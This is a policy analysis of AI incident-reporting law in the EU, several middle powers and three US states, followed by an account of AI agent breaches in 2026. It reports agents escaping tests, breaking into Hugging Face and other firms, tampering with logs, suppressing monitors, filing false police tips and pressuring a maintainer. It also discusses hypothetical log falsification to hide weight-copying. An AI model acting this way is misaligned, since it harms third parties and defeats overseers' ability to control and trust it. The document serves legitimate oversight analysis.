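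The regulator may reduce or waive the penalty for a company that had reasonable safeguards, followed its emergency plan and reported on time. Companies that report late or conceal an incident can expect a heavier penalty. This gives companies a reason to report, although leniency is at the regulator's discretion.

These deadlines still don't apply to most AI failures. A hiring tool that discriminates or a chatbot that encourages self-harm doesn't damage a network or its data, so neither is clearly a cybersecurity incident.

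### Twenty middle powers

Most countries have no company that trains the most capable models, so they can't easily regulate how those models are trained. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers places in this position, including the EU, that still have some influence over how people use AI because of their markets, regional standing or regulatory activity.

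The survey's 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents include recommendations as well as laws. Only 22% of provisions across the survey's four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting) were in binding law. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, so governments have often addressed these subjects while imposing few legal duties.

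Where reporting duties exist, they generally use channels from older regimes and fall on the organisations those regimes already supervised. In the survey, four in five of the bodies involved in governing general-purpose AI had mandates that predate it. If a bank's customer service model exposes account details, the bank may have to tell its financial regulator and its data protection authority, each by a separate deadline. The company that built the model may have no duty to tell anyone. If the same model then fails at a hospital, the report will probably go to a different regulator, and the common cause of the two failures may go unnoticed.

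Using existing laws for AI incident reports has the advantage that the regulator already has staff, forms and powers, and companies know whom to contact. But the deadlines in those laws apply only to the kinds of incidents the laws already cover. A 72-hour limit from data protection law starts only if the AI failure involves personal data, so it would not apply to a model that gives dangerous advice.

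Since 2022, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has required organisations to report many types of cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. In November 2025, the government published AI governance guidelines that recommend a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. The database could include failures that involve no attack, which the six-hour rule doesn't cover. Reporting would be voluntary, so it would depend on companies being willing to describe their own mistakes.

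South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies with the largest models to set up a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. This is closer to oversight of a company's internal procedures than to a deadline for reporting each incident.

The survey also draws on a comparison of EU and Californian law by Gomez and colleagues. They found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report, and no procedure for treating an incident more urgently when the harm would be irreversible. The survey found the same gaps among the middle powers. An error like the tax chatbot's, which cost each user only two dollars, could therefore escape reporting almost everywhere.

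The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information up to the end of August 2026. Most countries were better prepared institutionally than they were for technical evaluation or for checking whether companies comply. Making a ministry responsible for AI helps, but companies also need to know which failures to report, to whom and how soon.

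## Legal duties and voluntary channels in the United States

No general federal law in the United States requires AI developers to report incidents. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, has required companies that train the most capable models to report them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states define a reportable event in almost the same way, and the definition excludes nearly every failure that hurts nobody. Federal agencies invite voluntary reports of a much wider range of events.

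### Who has to report in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 calculations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can cross the threshold by continuing to train an older model. The threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations falls under the EU's rules for the most powerful models but isn't a frontier model in California.

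A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face fines for failing to do so. Large developers are also the only ones that must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of certain risk assessments.

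Companies that only use or adapt someone else's model generally have no duty under SB 53. In the invoice case, neither the accounting firm nor the software company would have had to report, unless the software company had trained a frontier model of its own. A hospital where an AI agent injures a patient may report it, but only the model's developer is required to.

The California Legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepted that their models might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need another law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and AI agents already make independent incident reporting urgent. They cite a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a worm (a program that spreads itself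 between devices) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Because these models run on local machines, their developers may never learn what a worm has done with them. Lowering California's threshold would cover more developers but wouldn't solve that problem.

### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- Compromised weights: someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
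- Catastrophic harm: harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- Loss of control: a developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to bring it out doesn't count.

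"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

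The table applies this wording to seven invented or simplified cases. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so some answers are arguable.

| Event | Critical safety incident? |
|---|---|
| An agent deletes 4,000 of a customer's files | No. Nobody is hurt, and the loss is far below $1 billion |
| A foreign spy agency copies a frontier model's weights | No, unless someone dies or is injured as a result |
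| An agent acting alone launches a cyberattack that destroys $900 million of property | No, if nobody is hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer |
| The same attack destroys $1.1 billion of property | Yes, as catastrophic harm |
| A model ranks an emergency call too low and the patient dies | Probably not. The model made a mistake, but nobody clearly lost control of it |
| A criminal uses a chatbot's expert help to make a chemical weapon that kills 40 people | Probably not. The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
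| A model doing routine work falsifies a log to hide an attempt to copy its own weights | Probably yes, as deception |

The duty to report stolen model weights begins only after the theft has hurt somebody. The state would have good reason to want to know at once, because a thief can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. In the EU, by contrast, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

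SB 53's whistleblower section defines a critical safety incident slightly more broadly, so that compromised model weights also count if they lead to property damage. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it doesn't widen the developer's duty to report.

A narrow trigger is reasonable because the authority gets few enough reports to read each one properly, and developers don't need legal advice every time an agent misbehaves. But an event that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property will usually be in the news within hours. The official report will then add some technical facts to what the authority already knows, although the Legislature's stated aim was to keep authorities promptly informed of "ongoing and emerging risks".

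### Deceiving the developer

Deception is the only kind of critical safety incident that requires no harm, and the kind outsiders are least likely to hear about. Suppose a developer uses its newest model to clean up its own software, and the model turns off a monitor and falsifies the log so that the monitor appears to have been running. Nobody outside the company would notice, but the developer must report the episode if it shows that the model has become materially more likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

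This category covers only a model that deceives its developer to try to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. It excludes a model that lies only to a customer or invents a result to please its user. An agent that breaks out of a test environment without trying to hide it may be just as dangerous, but it doesn't fit the wording either. This distinction is important for the breaches of 2026, including the one at Hugging Face.

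The exception for tests is sensible because developers deliberately put models in situations where deception would be useful, and they might run fewer tests if they had to report every successful deception. But the exception covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". If a model falsifies its logs during a test of hacking skill, the developer can't assume that the exception applies, because the test was designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

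The hardest question is what "materially increased catastrophic risk" means, since SB 53 gives no baseline for the comparison. Developers might disagree about whether a single falsified log shows a dangerous tendency or just a quickly fixed training error. The developer makes the first judgement, and if it decides not to report, the case may never reach an outside body.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries could reveal a worrying trend before anyone is hurt, but they needn't describe particular events.

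### What the report contains and who sees it

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, the agency that also coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires. The reporting form has to ask for only four things:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
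- "a short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it involved internal use of a frontier model.

The EU's reports are much longer and eventually cover the root cause. A Californian developer may amend its report if it learns more, so it doesn't need to finish its root-cause analysis before the deadline. But it doesn't have to send an amendment, so the state may never learn why the incident happened. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) criticises the state laws for requiring reports without specifying what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

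The limit drops to 24 hours when an incident is about to put someone's life at risk or could soon injure them seriously. The developer then has to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police. This deadline would apply if, for example, an agent had escaped its developer's control on a hospital network, had injured one patient by changing a drug dose, and was still changing doses.

If the agent has not yet injured anyone and has not deceived its developer, however, there has been no critical safety incident. The 24-hour rule applies only to such incidents, so on a literal reading SB 53 would not require the developer to warn of the danger to the next patient. This is an odd gap in a rule about imminent danger, although any sensible developer would call the hospital anyway, and other laws might require it to.

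Members of the public can use the same reporting channel, but the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and can choose whether to review those from the public. A nurse at the hospital could describe the changed doses, but she would struggle to explain why the event met the legal definition and could hardly report a deception inside the developer's systems.

The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't obtain them by filing a request. The Legislature reasoned that publishing details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The Office of Emergency Services or the state's attorney general may share the reports with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, security or public safety.

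From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also produce an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Few companies train models this large, so anonymity may be hard to preserve. If the office received only two reports in a year, almost any useful detail could identify a company, and the office might have to publish little more than the number of reports.

### Penalties and checks

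Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the fines don't apply to them.

A $1 million fine is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, while the EU could fine the same company up to $1.5 billion. A developer deciding whether to report is therefore likely to worry more about its reputation, or about lawsuits from people it has harmed, than about the US fine.

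The attorney general can also seek a fine when a large developer doesn't follow its own published safety framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to investigate every escape from a test environment, that promise becomes enforceable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

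Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will have to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". ARI's objection is strongest for deception, which leaves no injured person or damaged property to make anyone ask why the company had not reported it.

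### New York and Illinois

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois, all of which combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their incident-reporting rules differ mainly in how fast a developer must report and to whom.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
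|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reportable events | The four kinds above | The same | The same |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Start of the period | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief |
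| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
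| First annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

A 2026 amendment to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The guide says the amendment also replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with California's revenue threshold, and delayed enforcement until January 2027. The definition of a critical safety incident in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) matches California's almost word for word. IRMI, a publisher of guidance on risk and insurance, notes that the act exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models.

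The rules on when the reporting period starts affect how long a developer can delay a report. California's 15 days run from "discovering the critical safety incident". A developer that discovered a model had changed a log, then took three weeks to decide that the change amounted to a critical safety incident, could argue that the 15 days began only with that decision. New York's *Section 1422* (2026) makes that argument harder, because the 72 hours can also start when the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that such an incident has occurred. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the reasonable-belief test, so a developer can't gain time by putting off a formal decision.

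Reporting may also be easiest to expand in New York, out of the three states. The new office in the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules and, according to Morrison Foerster, can add reporting or publication requirements to further safety and transparency. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office every two years and share its running costs, which gives the office a list of the companies it oversees and some money to hire staff.

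Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the result. The audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and transparency, not the separate part on incident reporting, so the auditor doesn't have to look for unreported incidents. But the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor who found that a developer had never used its procedure would have to describe that as a deviation if it was material, and the developer would have to publish the audit report with any permitted redactions.

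That partly addresses ARI's complaint about verification. The auditor sees unredacted versions of the company's published documents and other material reasonably necessary for the audit, which could include the internal failure log.

### One deception, three states

Suppose that in 2027 a frontier developer is using an agent to fix bugs in its training software. At 10:00 on Monday 1 March, an engineer notices that lines are missing from a monitoring log. By 15:00 on Wednesday, her team has established that the agent deleted them to hide several failed attempts to copy the model's weights to an outside server. Nobody was hurt.

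If the company concludes that this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, its reports to New York and Illinois are due by 15:00 on Saturday. The California report is due on 16 March if the company counts from the missing lines, or on 18 March if it counts from the team's finding. Illinois has two recipients, so the company sends four reports in all. They can be nearly identical because the three states ask for almost the same facts.

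The company's lawyers might instead argue that the risk is under control because the safeguards stopped every attempt. A critic would answer that the agent's willingness to hide the attempts raises the risk, whether or not it succeeded this time. The critic has the better reading, since the definition covers deception that aims to subvert controls and doesn't require success. But if the lawyers prevail, none of the three states receives a report, and the only record is in the company's own log.

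The states may also need to compare the reports they receive. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending confidential reports to other states through an existing platform for financial regulators. This is more practical because New York's AI office is part of its financial regulator.

### The federal position

The main federal reporting channel is voluntary. In guidance from October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA ask developers to report control incidents (significant, uninstructed breaches of an agent's limits) to the government, even if the agent hides nothing and harms nobody. The agent that tried to copy its weights would clearly qualify. Developers in the United States may therefore soon be legally required to report a few extreme events to three states and invited to report many less serious ones to federal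 agencies.

The same month, a White House task force demanded immediate disclosure of incidents and ordered a process for it. This is stricter than any of the states' deadlines, but the demand is not a statute, and Congress has not backed it with a general duty to report or a fine for failing to report. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, also contains reporting provisions, but it had not become law by early December.

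*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that federal officials have also opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because they fear that too much regulation would slow its development. It nevertheless finds signs of a consensus on publishing safety frameworks, with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as well as the three states' laws.

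One argument for a single national law is compatible with supporting regulation. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute about a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) accepts that a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry. But Londono argues that it must override state laws, because experience with other digital technologies has shown that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing. So far, incident reporting rules differ little enough that a developer that can meet the 72-hour deadline can send much the same report everywhere. The argument would become stronger if ten more states each adopted their own definition of an incident.

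SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress replaced the state laws with a statute that did not require reporting, developers could have no general duty to report incidents to anyone in the United States.

State and federal rules can also be combined in a less drastic way. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an acceptable substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard, and it violates California law if it doesn't. Federal guidance that is otherwise voluntary could therefore become binding on a developer that chose it.

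The three states drafted this option differently. California doesn't require the federal standard to include a report to the state, so its Office of Emergency Services might not learn about incidents that companies report only to the federal government. New York requires developers to send its office a copy of each federal report at the same time. Illinois will accept a federal standard only if that standard also requires independent audits substantially equivalent to the state's own. Guidance that only invited developers to get in touch, without a firm deadline, would probably not qualify in any of the three states.

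### Proposals to change SB 53

California began reconsidering its law within a year. In September 2026 Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher AI safety bill in 2024, ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, then published its recommendations on 18 November.

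*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes recommendations that would expand incident reporting and require developers to prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models. Under the recommendations, the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. The state would also set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. One reason the governor's office gave was the dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on other companies' platforms.

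Wider reporting and the shutdown power depend on each other. An order to shut down a dangerous model is of little use if the state learns of the danger 15 days later, or isn't told at all because nobody has been hurt yet.

Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more sympathetic to the present law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report whose lead writer was Scott Singer. They see SB 53 as a way to produce evidence. Developers, which have most of the technical expertise, choose and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the Legislature cited when it passed SB 53, had set out this approach. But Ziosi and colleagues also conclude that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they count the triage of incident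 reports among the choices that will shape how the state manages risk for years.

Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

Public reaction to the November recommendations is hard to judge. Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports praise from safety advocates and policy researchers, but its source is the governor's own office, which had no reason to include opponents. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI called the report "excellent", and the auditing nonprofit AVERI urged the governor to call a special session of the Legislature or act under his existing powers.

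The most relevant industry objection is the Frontier Model Forum's earlier point about staffing. An emergency agency used to handling earthquakes would need engineers who can read an agent's trace, and a broader reporting trigger would worsen the shortage of such engineers. California could charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, as New York and Illinois do.

A broader trigger would also need careful wording. If the Legislature simply removed the words about death and injury from SB 53's definition, any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control would become reportable. Requiring reports of theft is easy to defend. But SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, so a developer might have to decide whether an agent that ignored an instruction to stop after ten files had escaped its control. The federal definition of a control incident avoids some of this difficulty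 by referring to the limits set by the operator, but it still depends on the undefined word "significant".

Each year from 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident. Changing that definition will take a new law, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation when he takes office in January.

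## How the AI agent breaches of 2026 came to light

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and published an account of it without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its models four days later. California's SB 53 and the EU's reporting duty for the most powerful models were both in force, but neither brought the breach to light. By October, Anthropic, Meta and Google had confirmed that their own models had entered real organisations' systems during tests.

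### Early warnings at OpenAI

The agents were taking a hacking test in which each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents that got stuck on these looked for answers elsewhere.

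OpenAI had weeks of warning. According to its technical report, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that there had been forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity in the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the hacking test and found them using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. A second alert followed the next day, and responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

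The monitoring worked fairly well, since the June alert led responders to the right test two weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face, but triage and escalation failed. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although other staff had seen it in May and June. A failure log is much less useful if the people handling one entry don't see related ones.

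On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the software service, about the flaw the agents had exploited. Security teams have an established routine for reporting flaws to the software's maker, but no law clearly required OpenAI to tell anyone that its agents had taken over the service.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, weren't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI has since used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

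### Two investigations of one attack

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They obtained credentials, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When its staff tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, the requests were blocked by the models' safeguards, which could not distinguish a victim from an attacker. The staff used an open model on their own machines instead.

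Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company recommended that users replace their access tokens, and said it had informed law enforcement and didn't know which model was behind the attack. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated 20 July, only four days later, titled *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). It attributes the breach to an autonomous agent without naming a developer. The OECD could record only what Hugging Face had published.

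On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's network led staff to start shutting down the hacking test. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. The two companies had been investigating the same attack. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials, and said that it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

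OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July. Its post said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but didn't mention the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident and a few more during other tests. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that details were still emerging piecemeal and that OpenAI was under heavy pressure to say more.

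The full technical report came out on 26 August, along with an independent report on the models' behaviour by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the June alert, which the public learned of 60 days after it happened.

### Testing the breach against SB 53

California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach clearly falls outside three of them.

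**Compromised weights.** There were no reports of death or injury, so this category doesn't apply, whatever the agents reached inside OpenAI's network.

The agents' conduct fits the definition of catastrophic risk well, because they evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But nobody was reported hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

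**Loss of control.** Most people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents. Again, however, SB 53 requires a death or an injury.

The deception category requires no harm. Whether this incident fell under it is arguable, but a cautious developer would have reported it. OpenAI's technical report describes models that sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The law's exception for tests probably doesn't apply, since this test was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that misleading a program that grades a test isn't the same as subverting its developer's controls or monitoring. It could also dispute that the deception showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, although it has called the whole incident a "warning shot".

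California would have learned little from a report. If the 15 days had started on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's public announcement, and it needed to include only a short description. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told Pho that California should have adopted his earlier, broader bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for break-ins during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). One expert pointed out that such rules could also hold back competitors with less money.

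### The EU notice and California's lawsuit

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that deadline applied and OpenAI first knew of its models' involvement on 20 July, the notice was due by 25 July. The paper doesn't give the date of the notice, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

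California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). He didn't need SB 53 to investigate. On 16 November he sued the company, accusing it of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The state now says the Hugging Face hack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

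The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI officials told Bonta's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. The state says OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about.

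These are one side's allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company pointed to its technical and independent reports and said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of "loss of control", which could mean anything from an agent ignoring an instruction to one breaking into another company.

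Bonta also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving OpenAI, the incident might fit SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face breach does. But reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

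OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April.

In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations and Irregular, the partner that ran the test environments, on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had not yet managed to reach one of the organisations. The other two had not noticed the breaches.

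The evidence had been in Anthropic's stored transcripts for up to three months. A company can keep complete records of what its agents do and still log no failure, because someone has to read the records and recognise one. In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress again asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had seen odd activity before 23 July. The company's reply to their first letter had not addressed the question.

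The first search also missed an incident. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

When Anthropic disclosed this fourth breach in September, it also revised its explanation of the first three. In July it had called them closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Mythos 5, for example, had dismissed considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude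 said it believed.

The revision is a good argument for reporting in stages. The July post correctly described what the models had done and to whom, but its explanation of why was revised less than two months later. If a law had required a definitive root cause within days, the official record might have contained the wrong one.

### Visa applications and a false murder tip

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed several less serious incidents. They included 20 incomplete visa applications, one submitted in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Hoefer notes that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

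The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it filled in a form on a website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about one of them. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records marked the tip as spam and that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them.

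Anthropic discovered the fake murder tip on 28 September, contacted Philadelphia police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). Anthropic said the newly disclosed incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and turned off internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring worked.

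SB 53 would not have required a report in either case. The visa applications hurt nobody, and although the model gave false information to the police, the law covers deception only when a model deceives its developer. Anthropic nevertheless said it had notified every government agency involved and briefed the White House.

### Meta, Google and a British test

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

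The UK government's AI Security Institute brought one further case to light. It revealed on 4 August that agents running on Claude Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during its tests. The institute didn't need a report from Anthropic because it had run the tests itself. According to the first letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, one agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic said in a statement on X, quoted by CNN (2026), that the institute had tested the models under "deliberately permissive conditions" and that there was no evidence of an escape from a secure environment.

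### The dates compared

The table shows when each event happened, who learned of it, and when. All dates are in 2026, and a blank means the accounts above don't give a date.

| Event | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Authority told | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July; had already detected it | Law enforcement by 16 July, by Hugging Face | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
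| First three Anthropic breaches | From April | 24 July | 27 July; one not yet reached by 30 July | | 30 July |
| Fourth Anthropic breach | January | August | By September | | September |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | | | | Authority ran the test | 4 August, by the institute |
| 20 visa applications | May and August | | By 10 October | By 10 October | 9 October |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 7 October (the same police) | 9 October |
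| Meta model enters a company's systems | | | | | August |
| Google model enters three companies' systems | | | | | September |

Public databases are a poor source for these intervals. The AI Incident Database's *Anthropic* page dates the Claude Opus 4.7 breach to 30 July, the day Anthropic announced it. Anyone relying on that date would conclude that Anthropic disclosed the breach the day it happened. The OECD monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, although its text correctly places the breaches between April and July.

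### Which delays a deadline would shorten

Most of the delay in these cases came before the developer knew about the incident. The false tip went undetected for 72 days, and Anthropic then took nine days to tell the police. A 72-hour deadline starting at discovery would have moved the notice from 7 October to 1 October, cutting six of the 81 days. California's 15-day limit would have made no difference. A duty to report immediately, which the White House demanded that October, could have cut nine days at most.

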